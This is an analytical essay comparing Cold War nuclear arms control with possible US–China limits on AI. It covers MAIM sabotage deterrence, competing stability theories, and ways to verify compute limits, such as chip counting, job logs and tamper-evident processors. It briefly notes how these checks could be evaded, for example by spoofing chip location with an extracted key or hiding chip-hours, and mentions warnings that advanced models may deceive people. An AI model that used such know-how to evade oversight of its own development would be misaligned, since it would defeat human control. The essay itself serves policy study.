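In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and would hold whatever happened in the AI race. The two governments reached it despite the gap in compute and chips, so not every AI agreement requires parity. But like the test ban, this one does not limit how much capability either side may build.

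The claim that limits on training computation need parity would be wrong if China signed a binding cap while its largest training runs were several times smaller than America's, and got no compensating advantage elsewhere. It would count just as strongly against the claim if the United States signed an equal cap that stopped American companies first. But if China expected to catch up within a year when it signed, it would be in roughly the position of the Soviet Union in mid-1968, and its signature would show only that expected parity is enough. A Chinese signature while the gap was steady or widening would be much stronger evidence against the claim.

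The claim that a deal needs rough parity could also weaken without a new treaty. It would lose its best Cold War example if Soviet records showed that the leadership would have accepted Johnson's proposed freeze in 1964 had it not required inspectors.

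## Whether the rivals must first share an idea of stability

Catching up in missiles gave the Soviet Union a reason to accept a freeze on launchers, but it does not explain why both governments also agreed in 1972 to leave almost all their cities undefended. A common explanation is that both had come to believe that missile defences drive an arms race and that two nuclear powers are safer if each stays vulnerable to the other's retaliation. If the superpowers needed this shared belief before they could limit their forces, the United States and China may need a common view of what makes AI competition dangerous before they can limit AI. Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND ask for something similar, a shared understanding of "AI stability".

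### The case against missile defence

Around 1960 American strategists began to argue that missile defences could be dangerous, even though they destroy only incoming weapons. They argued that a defence could tempt its owner to strike first and could also drive an arms race in peacetime.

Suppose country B has 50 warheads and wants to be sure that 50 could reach country A. A builds 100 interceptors and expects each to have an even chance of stopping a warhead. B cannot test A's interceptors, so its planners assume that all of them will work and add 100 warheads. If A's estimate was right, the defence would stop 50 of the 150 warheads. By paying for a defence, A has doubled the number of warheads that would hit it, from 50 to 100. A could build more interceptors, but B can keep up cheaply as long as a warhead costs less than an interceptor.

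Few politicians would reach this conclusion unaided. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, makes the strongest case that experts led them to it. Adler calls these experts an "epistemic community", a group who share a theory of how something works and use it to advise governments. The superpowers had never fought a nuclear war, so their leaders could not learn from experience what would start or prevent one. They relied on the abstract models of American strategists and scientists. In Adler's account, American politicians took up some of these ideas, the government kept them as policy, and the ideas then spread abroad until they became a common understanding. The experts belonged to several factions, which agreed on enough to take the same side against their rivals.

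Adler contrasts this account with structural realism, which explains what states do mainly by the distribution of power among them. For a realist, parity might have been enough to produce the treaties. If Adler is right, two equally strong powers with different theories of nuclear war might have kept building defences, and missiles to overwhelm each other's defences.

### From Pugwash to Glassboro

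Scientists took the argument to the Soviets before American leaders did. In January 1964, at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, the American engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann set out the case against missile defence. Most of their Soviet colleagues were unconvinced.

People from the same circles also advised presidents. In January 1967 Defense Secretary McNamara put the question of missile defence to President Johnson. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) lists among those present James Killian, George Kistiakowsky, Jerome Wiesner and Donald Hornig, who between them had served as science adviser to every president since 1957. Wiesner and Walt Rostow, who was also there, had attended a Pugwash conference in Moscow in 1960.

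The following month in London, Prime Minister Harold Wilson and Foreign Secretary George Brown put the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) contains notes that an American diplomat copied from the British record. Kosygin replied scornfully that any child knew offensive weapons were cheaper, and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He said mankind could live in peace if every country perfected its defences.

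But Kosygin also said he fully understood that one side's defences would prompt the other to build new offensive weapons. He admitted that defences were very costly and said he did not want to develop them. His practical objection was that a government that gave up missile defence would spend the savings on offensive missiles. So he already accepted the central step of the American argument, but doubted that a ban on defences alone would stop the arms race.

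In June 1967 Johnson and Kosygin met at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch, at Johnson's request, McNamara argued for limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, a digest of the talks, suggests that Kosygin and McNamara partly misunderstood each other. Kosygin replied that he would agree if the Americans considered both kinds of weapon together, and McNamara repeated that this was what he had meant. Kosygin was still upset about an earlier speech in which McNamara had compared the costs of offensive and defensive weapons.

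Two days later Johnson tried a different argument. He said he had held back from fully authorising an American missile defence and that an agreement would spare both countries an increase in their military budgets. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows Kosygin still objecting that the proposals seemed to cover only defensive systems. He also said that discussing military budgets would be academic while the Vietnam War continued.

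That August a Soviet diplomat told an American that McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin alone, because the large audience had inhibited him. The diplomat added that people in Moscow who opposed an agreement, apparently in the military, could raise technical arguments that no diplomat could answer. This supports part of Adler's case, because even a sympathetic official needed experts on his side to win the debate at home.

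### What changed in Moscow

By the time strategic arms talks began in 1969, Moscow had reversed its position and was pressing for a treaty on missile defence, while resisting the limits on offensive forces that Washington wanted. In the preamble to the ABM Treaty of 1972, the two governments agreed that limiting defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons and reduce the risk of nuclear war. This was the reasoning behind the American position that Kosygin had called misanthropic five years earlier.

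This reversal is the best evidence for Adler's theory, but it has a simpler explanation. In 1967 the Soviet Union was doing more work on missile defence than the United States. That September, Washington announced its own system, which the Nixon administration redesigned in 1969. Moscow now had a reason to stop a contest in which the Americans had better technology. It might have wanted the same treaty without accepting any of the strategists' ideas about stability.

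Each government's choice of offensive weapons helps to separate the two explanations. A state that valued mutual vulnerability for its own sake would not have built weapons that could destroy the other side's missiles in their silos. Both superpowers built them. The Soviet Union kept the interceptors around Moscow that the treaty allowed, built shelters for its leaders, and from the mid-1970s deployed the SS-18, a huge missile whose warheads could threaten American silos. The American historian Richard Pipes argued in 1977 that Soviet generals still planned to fight and win a nuclear war.

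Most Soviet war plans remain secret, so historians must infer a good deal from weapons and published military writing, which are ambiguous evidence. A general may prepare to fight a war because he expects to win it, or because preparing is his job. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay mainly about AI, says that both superpowers toyed with first-strike weapons and war-fighting doctrines, but that their senior political leaders always recognised that a large nuclear strike would be futile. If so, the leaders on both sides shared a fear of nuclear war, but their military planners had not turned that fear into a shared doctrine.

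The American government did not consistently follow the doctrine either. As Cameron tells it, Nixon wanted Congress to fund a missile defence mainly so that he could trade it for a halt to the Soviet build-up. But the Vietnam War had turned many senators against new weapons, and the funding passed by one vote in August 1969. By late 1970 the arms talks had stalled, Nixon had no way out of Vietnam, and his approach to China had produced nothing. The White House needed a success, so it sped up the talks. In May 1971 the two governments agreed to combine a treaty on missile defence, which mattered most to Moscow, with some limits on offensive weapons.

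Nixon then presented the agreements to Congress in the strategists' language, saying that they reduced fear by reducing its causes. In private he thought that only American strength kept the world from becoming communist. His administration went ahead with more MIRVs and with studies for a new land-based missile, a new submarine missile and a new bomber. Some officials hoped that better weapons could limit the damage to the United States in a nuclear war. Others wanted to reassure allies, who might otherwise doubt American protection and build their own bombs. Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, also made these programmes a condition of his support for the agreements. Cameron concludes that the weapons improvements Schelling disliked helped hold together the political order that arms control protected.

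Cameron also cites the historian Vladislav Zubok, who thinks Soviet leaders negotiated to turn their growing military power into diplomatic influence and prestige. That motive has little to do with missile defence, and a leader who held it could sign a treaty based on American theory without believing the theory.

### A race that neither side wanted to run

A weaker claim fits this evidence better. Perhaps the superpowers could agree without a common doctrine, as long as there was one contest that each preferred to avoid for its own reasons. Kosygin thought defences were too expensive, and Johnson wanted to hold down the military budget. Later, Moscow feared American technology, and Nixon saw that Congress might not fund a large system anyway. These motives overlapped enough to support the ABM Treaty.

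But overlapping interests were not enough. Both governments knew in 1967 that missile defence was expensive, yet they did not sign the ABM Treaty until 1972. Soviet leaders first had to see the United States start a defence programme, and they wanted to be sure of an equal offensive force. Vietnam also had to stop being a reason to refuse talks.

The experts still made an important contribution, because overlapping interests do not determine what a treaty should contain. Kosygin thought a limit on defensive weapons was the wrong place to begin, and many American voters would have agreed with him. Strategists explained why this odd limit might suit both sides. Their most plausible achievement was to make the bargain thinkable and give both governments a respectable way to describe it. This is a smaller role than Adler's theory gives them, though a pure balance-of-power explanation would not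 allow them even that.

Even in Washington, not every leader accepted the idea. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a nationwide missile defence and asked whether it would be better to save lives than to avenge them, which was close to what Kosygin had said in London. The ABM Treaty outlived Reagan's presidency, so a government can keep a stabilising agreement while its leader rejects the theory behind it. For AI, this suggests looking for a particular race that Washington and Beijing would both prefer to avoid, even if they never agree on a general theory of stability.

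### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known attempt at a theory of stability for AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They call the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

The argument begins with a state that is about to build superintelligence before anyone else. Its rivals face a threat to their survival whether or not that state keeps control of the system, so they will act to stop it. They can sabotage a training run through spies or cyberattacks or, as a last resort, destroy data centres and power supplies. A leading state that understands this will see that a bid for dominance would probably end in sabotage, and will not attempt it.

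This threat can exist without a signed agreement. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already more or less in this position, but want them to make it safer. They recommend that governments make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors use AI to check projects without exposing trade secrets. Their strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and staying competitive with rivals.

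They compare this to the ABM Treaty. Each side would leave its data centres open to sabotage, as the superpowers left their cities open to missiles. Its rival could then rely on sabotage and would have less reason to start a war in panic.

For deterrence to work, Beijing has to believe that American superintelligence would end either Communist Party rule or China's standing as a great power. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists this as the theory's first premise. It adds that the threat depends on the size of the capability gap, since reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not automatically make the United States supreme. If Chinese models stay nearly as good as American ones, China has much less to fear.

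Each state would also have to know how close the other was to a breakthrough. An engineer may not know in advance what a new training method will produce, and a foreign spy is unlikely to know more. A government might therefore miss a breakthrough or attack a project that was no threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this uncertainty its main criticism.

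Within weeks of the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. According to Mazarr's later summary, they did not think the threat was credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also saw no obvious point at which a government should strike. A state that expected to finish before its rival struck might race faster, since superintelligence could then protect it. Each side would be almost paranoid about the other, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

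Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM reverses the nuclear precedent. The Cold War balance rested on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state has to attack before its rival finishes its AI project. The system would depend on the same incentive to move early that the arms controllers of 1960 had tried to remove.

RAND had called a threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They also think military cyber units need little encouragement, because preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is already their job.

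Hendrycks may well be right that sabotage will happen. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by harming the other, whatever the other does. The United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round both choose sabotage. That result supports his prediction more than his recommendation, because both countries would prefer a different outcome and nothing in the single-round game keeps sabotage from escalating.

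It is doubtful that either country would go as far as bombing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine that one nuclear power would attack another over an activity that looked harmless, especially while leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They add that governments have taken such risks before, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. An attack would become more likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

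### Surviving a rival's lead

RAND researchers have proposed alternatives in which the United States protects its AI industry instead of leaving it exposed. In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller set out one such strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. It aims neither to win nor to slow the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter any new weapons AI gave its adversaries. If it could ride out a period in which China was ahead, both governments would have less reason to risk a war.

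Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. The closest parallel to Rideout is probably the missile submarine, which each superpower built for its own protection and which did not require the other side to accept any theory of stability. Rideout therefore appeals to people who doubt that Beijing and Washington will agree on much.

Mazarr's version, called Resilient Equilibrium, adds a formal promise not to attack a rival's AI development, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would make an attack worthwhile. The argument depends largely on this forecast. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI, and think this may be an early stage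 of a much faster process.

These American proposals contradict each other on the question that the ABM Treaty settled for missiles, so a Chinese official who asked for the American theory of stability would get at least two answers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal requires data centres to remain vulnerable, while RAND's researchers want to harden, hide and disperse them. Under nuclear theory, missiles should be protected and cities left exposed, but a data centre resembles both, so the theory does not settle the disagreement. If a country needs its AI to defend itself after an attack, protecting the data centre is like putting missiles on submarines. If the data centre is about to produce a system that could disarm everyone else, protecting it is more like missile defence.

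American experts also disagree about how great the danger is. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage warns that unrestrained competition invites disaster, while Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could strengthen stability. James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that would protect a nuclear deterrent. If Fearon is right, a country that lost the race would still have its deterrent, and there would be much less reason for MAIM or the fear behind it.

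The United States could also try to reassure China directly. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how it could show that it would not use powerful AI to destroy another state, even if it were able to. A peaceful government could easily promise this, but an aggressive one could make the same promise and break it after gaining the advantage. A credible signal therefore has to require an aggressive government to give up more than it expects to gain, and with superintelligence the gain might be enormous. Intentions can also change, because new leaders take office and great power may make existing leaders more ambitious.

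Washington could go further and make its own aggression difficult. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave, and changing how the US government authorises their use. Their more speculative ideas include technical measures to make AI capabilities degrade automatically.

They think Beijing's uncertainty makes it easier to reassure. Suppose Beijing sees a one in two chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, the same chance that the United States will obtain it, and the same chance that Washington would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The combined chance is one in eight. If American measures cut the last estimate to one in four, the combined chance falls to one in sixteen, which might be low enough to make a preventive war look like the worse risk.

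### How the two governments describe the danger

On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries must keep refining "measures to forestall loss of control" and ensure that AI always remains under human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and similar statements. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called reckless competition a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people ignore. China's ambassador to the United Nations said in 2023 that mankind must be able to press a stop button at critical moments.

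Chinese scientists have been blunter. Andrew Yao, a leader of China's AI safety institute, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. Yi Zeng, another of its leaders, has told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and said on a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough.

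American officials have more often talked about winning. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and in September 2026 he played down calls for a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues say that China, by contrast, is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do.

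The roles have partly reversed since the 1967 Glassboro summit, where the Americans described a common danger to a sceptical Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Now China's leader, Xi Jinping, warns publicly about losing control of AI, and the American president is more dismissive. But McNamara told Kosygin that a particular weapon would make both countries less safe and asked him to limit it. Xi's statements are not equivalent, because a government can promise to keep AI under human control while building the most powerful AI it can.

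The Chinese statements may also reveal less than they appear to. MIRI wants an international halt and compiled them to show that China might cooperate, so its memo is a selection of favourable evidence. China would gain from a general slowdown, and its proposals usually place new rules under the United Nations, where it has more influence than in American-led groups. None of this proves that Xi is insincere. Gromyko may well have meant his call for low missile ceilings, even though it served Soviet interests.

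MAIM requires governments to fear sudden strategic defeat by a rival's AI, which is different from fearing uncontrolled AI. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. On this evidence, Beijing does not expect a sudden strategic defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert as American ones to AI's strategic importance. As one sign of concern, Patell and Guest report that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as evidence of American state power. Beijing may therefore interpret an American company's boast as a statement of US government policy.

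Agreement on principles can also hide a lack of openness about practice. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) found that, almost a year after Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear weapons, the United States and China were still opaque about the role of AI in the systems their leaders use to command nuclear forces.

### Signs of a common view

The Soviet record suggests watching what governments ask for. Moscow's change of position on missile defence between 1967 and 1969 was more informative than anything Kosygin said over lunch, although the motives for it remain uncertain. A similar change today would be China asking for limits on automated AI research that would also restrain Chinese companies, or the United States offering to leave some data centres open to inspection.

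A government would be more persuasive if it acted at its own disadvantage. If Beijing held back a leading Chinese model because its testers feared they could not control it, while American companies remained free to continue, the decision would be hard to dismiss as a ploy. The same would be true if Washington delayed an American model that China could not yet match. A Chinese call for everyone to pause is much weaker evidence while China is behind.

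Scientists from the two countries could use the same safety tests while their generals planned to exploit the first breakthrough. A better sign of a shared idea of stability would be military budgets, training manuals and internal instructions that describe losing control of AI as a danger to the state, especially if officials did not write them for foreigners to read.

If the two governments kept a treaty for years while still disagreeing about superintelligence, that would be strong evidence that rivals do not need a shared theory of stability. Signing alone would not settle the question, because they could sign for different reasons.

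## What could be counted then and what can be counted now

Even when two governments both want to avoid a race, each needs to know that the other has stopped racing. During the Cold War, each side's ability to observe the other's weapons strongly influenced which weapons the treaties limited. In 1963 the superpowers banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where a test can be mistaken for an earthquake. In 1972 they limited missile silos but not the number of warheads on the missiles inside.

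### Three inspections or seven

In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban on all nuclear tests. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). But the posts' recordings did not always show whether a tremor was an explosion or an earthquake, and American officials thought the only way to find out was to visit the site.

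Washington asked for 20 inspection visits a year, a fifth of the number of unidentified tremors it expected in the Soviet Union, which implies about 100 tremors. Moscow proposed three visits in August 1960, withdrew the offer in November 1961, and returned to two or three at the end of 1962. By February 1963 Washington had lowered its request to seven, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the inspectors would work.

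A misunderstanding made the last stage harder. Late in 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean spoke informally twice with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets apparently believed that the United States would accept two to four inspections, and on 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy agreeing to that number. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that Dean's aide confirmed the higher figures, but Soviet negotiators kept citing the lower ones.

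If Moscow had hidden ten tests among 100 tremors and inspectors had chosen sites at random, they would have found at least one test about 90% of the time with 20 visits, 53% with seven, 42% with five, and 27% with three. Real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites and done better. Even so, Washington's move from 20 visits to seven had reduced the chance of catching a test by more than a move from five to three would have.

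The two governments struggled to agree on the last few inspection visits because both cared about what else inspectors would see. President Eisenhower had hoped inspection would open Soviet society to "qualified observers". Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. The Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted anyone could police a ban on underground tests, and they thought American security depended on further testing anyway.

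On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators that he would allow no inspections. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and finished it in 12 days. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. But Burr and Montford point out that underground testing then became routine, and that the United States and the Soviet Union used it to develop new weapons.

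### What a satellite can see

Reconnaissance satellites let the superpowers limit missiles without inspectors. The treaties called such methods "national technical means", a term that covers satellites and any other sensors a state can use without entering its rival's territory. According to a declassified National Reconnaissance Office study, the word "technical" came from the Soviet side. The vague term was useful because the United States did not publicly admit to photographing other countries from space until 1978.

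Missile silos are easy to count by satellite because they take months to dig, stay in one place and look like little else. Satellite photographs can also show submarines under construction and how many launch tubes they have, but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. SALT I closely followed these limits, counting silos and tubes but not warheads. In a 1972 speech quoted by The Space Review, CIA director Richard Helms said photographic satellites were the primary means of verifying the agreement.

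Warheads were left out partly because they were hard to see, but also because Washington and Moscow disagreed about what to limit. The *Special SALT Brief* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, says that Washington wanted to limit the testing and deployment of MIRVs, while Moscow wanted to limit production and deployment but refused the inspections that a production limit would have required. An American who took part in the talks told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that a ban on flight tests would have been enough. Other countries can observe long-range missile tests, and a general would hesitate to rely on warheads that had never been tested in flight.

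A test ban would have frozen the American lead in MIRVs. The same American said that senior Soviet officials thought their government would have accepted a ban, but that Kissinger was not confident enough to let the delegation try. According to the briefing notes, MIRVs were also the only offensive programme the United States had under way. Checking compliance was genuinely difficult, but that difficulty also gave Washington a respectable reason to keep a weapon it wanted.

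Satellites are useful for verification only if the other side does not blind them or hide what they are meant to observe. In the SALT I text reproduced by the National Academies, each country promises not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, which include satellites, and not to use deliberate concealment to defeat them. The ABM Treaty protected satellites in the same way. Twelve years before these agreements, the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

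The INF Treaty of 1987 allowed inspectors, whom Khrushchev had refused 24 years earlier. The missiles it banned were small and travelled on vehicles, so satellites could lose track of them at night. START I extended inspection to long-range missiles in 1991.

### How much an inspector may see

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why inspection took so long. They start by asking why rivals rarely agree to buy fewer weapons, when arms races are expensive and both sides could usually gain from such a deal. Fear of cheating is only part of the answer, they argue, because a state can always prove its good faith by letting the other side inspect its weapons.

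1. An agreement holds only if each state expects its rival to catch cheating often enough to make it a bad bet.
2. If satellites and spies can do this unaided, the rivals can sign without inspections, as they did in SALT I.
3. If satellites and spies are not enough, the state under inspection has to reveal more. Inspectors at a missile factory may also learn about other missiles, weak defences or good targets.
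4. Beyond some level of openness, the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement.
5. A deal is therefore possible only if the openness needed to catch cheating is below the level that makes the inspected state unsafe. Often it is not.

Their model gives the first step an exact form. If we ignore the lower value of future gains, a state complies when

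[p + d × (1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − c

Here p is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the rival detects it if it has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the deal, which the cheat would lose. G is the gain from success relative to being punished, and c is the programme's cost. Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and c is 1. To deter cheating, the rival has to detect the programme a third of the time if its chance of success is one in ten, and seven times in eight if the chance is one in five. A weapon that a cheat can build quickly therefore needs much closer inspection, and closer inspection is more likely to expose other secrets.

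By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The sites they most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspection for a reason close to Khrushchev's. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and its safety depended on keeping the shortage secret.

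The INF negotiators found a way to verify compliance while limiting what inspectors could learn. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. It later proposed permanent access to a single Soviet missile factory, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were using secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

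Coe and Vaynman also credit satellites with the difference between the failed freeze of 1964 and SALT I. That is hard to prove, because the Soviet Union caught up in missiles during the same years. Inspection technology also does not fully explain the 1987 agreement, which came two years after a new Soviet leader took office. Vaynman's later book argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can itself create opportunities for arms control, according to New Books Network's summary, *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

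### A radar and a laboratory

Sceptics of arms control say that the Soviet Union cheated and that the United States tolerated it. A National Institute for Public Policy paper argues that American governments are reluctant to act on violations because they want to protect the negotiating process, and that they keep to agreements long after their opponents have stopped. Two Soviet violations support this charge to very different degrees.

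The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of each country, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could help guide a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 photographs from American satellites revealed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border, that had already been under construction for several years. Moscow said it was for tracking spacecraft. Within months the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of a probable violation, and it kept up the pressure. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze did not admit the breach until 1989. The Soviet Union took the radar down without ever having used it, so it gained no military benefit.

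The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme far more successfully. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, it placed much of the work inside a civilian organisation, Biopreparat, whose laboratories also did legitimate research and looked from above like any other pharmaceutical institute. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Moscow blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Even then, the United States opposed routine inspections under the convention, mainly to protect its own biological defence work.

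AI hardware is currently hard to hide, as the radar was. A large data centre takes months to build, uses as much electricity as a city and needs chips that come from very few factories. Its activities are harder to verify, as Biopreparat's were, because a forbidden training run and a permitted one use the same building, the same chips and often the same staff. Monitoring will become more difficult as better methods let developers train dangerous models with fewer chips. A treaty that relies on counting hardware therefore controls training only indirectly.

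### Counting chips

| What a treaty might limit | How a rival could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Factory and sales records, visits, cameras, location signals from the chips | Smuggling, and chips sold before tracking began |
| Data centres and power | Satellites, electricity records, visits | Many small sites can train one model together |
| Training runs | Logs of chip use, repeat runs of samples, devices attached to chips | Checks may expose secret code |
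| Model capabilities | Tests on secure hardware | The state may submit a different model, and the tests are immature |
| Weights | Security that keeps the file inside a monitored data centre | One stolen copy is enough |
| Algorithms | Interviews, whistleblowers, spies | A few people can carry the knowledge in their heads |
| Purpose | Close monitoring of the model in use | One model serves civilian and military users |

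Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, made the early case that chips could be as manageable as nuclear weapons. Baker found a nuclear precedent for each reason states resist verification. Data-centre locations may be secret, but the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were. Inspections would be costly, but probably no more than inspections of civilian nuclear material. AI has no tradition of inspection, but every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one.

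Baker also found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures, though undiscovered violations would not appear in that record. Weaker systems did fail, as in Iraq before 1991, when inspectors concentrated on declared sites and missed secret ones where Iraq came close to building a bomb. Baker's optimism about AI covers only rules on training with large numbers of specialised chips, and it assumes that engineers first develop a way to inspect those chips without exposing what runs on them.

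*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys how inspectors might count and locate AI chips. In the simplest method, which needs no new technology, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that they stay there. Inspectors could also check a chip's rough location by having it reply to signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

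A data centre's operator could log the jobs its chips run and how long they take, so that inspectors can check how the chips are used. Inspectors would re-run a sample of the logged jobs in a facility that both sides trusted, and the operator would then show that the unexplained chip hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

The lower a treaty sets its limit, the more accurate these accounts must be. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft, would take a single H100 about 280,000 hours at full speed. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips has about 88 million chip-hours a year, so a cheat would have to hide only 0.3% of them. A run a hundred times larger would use about a third of the year's total and be much harder to hide.

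Inspectors could instead restrict the connections between chips. Training a large model across many chips means moving huge amounts of data between them, whereas sending text answers to users takes very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting chips communicate freely within groups of, say, 128 but giving each group only a low-bandwidth link to the outside. The data centre could still serve customers but could not efficiently combine its groups for training. This too works best with a high limit, because a single group of 128 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about three months.

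A more ambitious idea is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip, in a casing that detects tampering. The processor could record what the chip does or block forbidden uses, and report only whether the chip followed the rules. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

Neither government would trust a device that the other had made alone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that each side supply its own processor and that the device lock itself if the two processors give different results. Each side could also make one of two nested casings. Inspectors would take some finished devices apart. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one device from a batch of 1,000 sabotaged ones.

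Those odds may be good enough to prevent a large secret training run, which would need many compromised chips. They do not help prevent the theft of a finished model, which Aarne and Petrie think might take only one compromised device. SALT I did not have this problem, because a missile left out of the count would have added only one missile to a side's force.

Very little of this was in use between governments by late 2026. Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research. When AI company employees called for a way to pace automated research in July 2026, they were still asking the US government to help develop the tools. The channel for reporting incidents that Trump and Xi agreed in September includes no verification. If the two governments wanted a verified limit soon, they would have to rely mainly on visits, cameras, records and interviews.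 Interviews may be more useful than they seem, since a scientist exposed the Soviet biological programme.

### When soldiers and customers share a model

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that better tools will be enough. Their *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects the chances of cooperation. Their chapter in the Perry World House and RAND volume places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because two problems compound each other. Military AI looks like civilian AI, so inspectors have to look closely, but AI is used so widely in the economy and the armed forces that close inspection exposes much more than they need to see.

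Inspectors at a nuclear reactor have to look closely, but they learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe reject the idea of an "IAEA for AI" because they think inspecting AI would reveal more. To check a general-purpose model, they argue, inspectors would probably need its algorithms, its training data and details of how its owner uses it.

This objection is strong against inspecting models but weaker against counting chips, which reveals much less. The secure processors that Aarne and Petrie describe are meant to work like the INF Treaty's factory sensor, revealing only the answer to one question. But the sensor only had to recognise a type of missile, while an AI device would have to recognise a forbidden computation that its owner might be trying to disguise.

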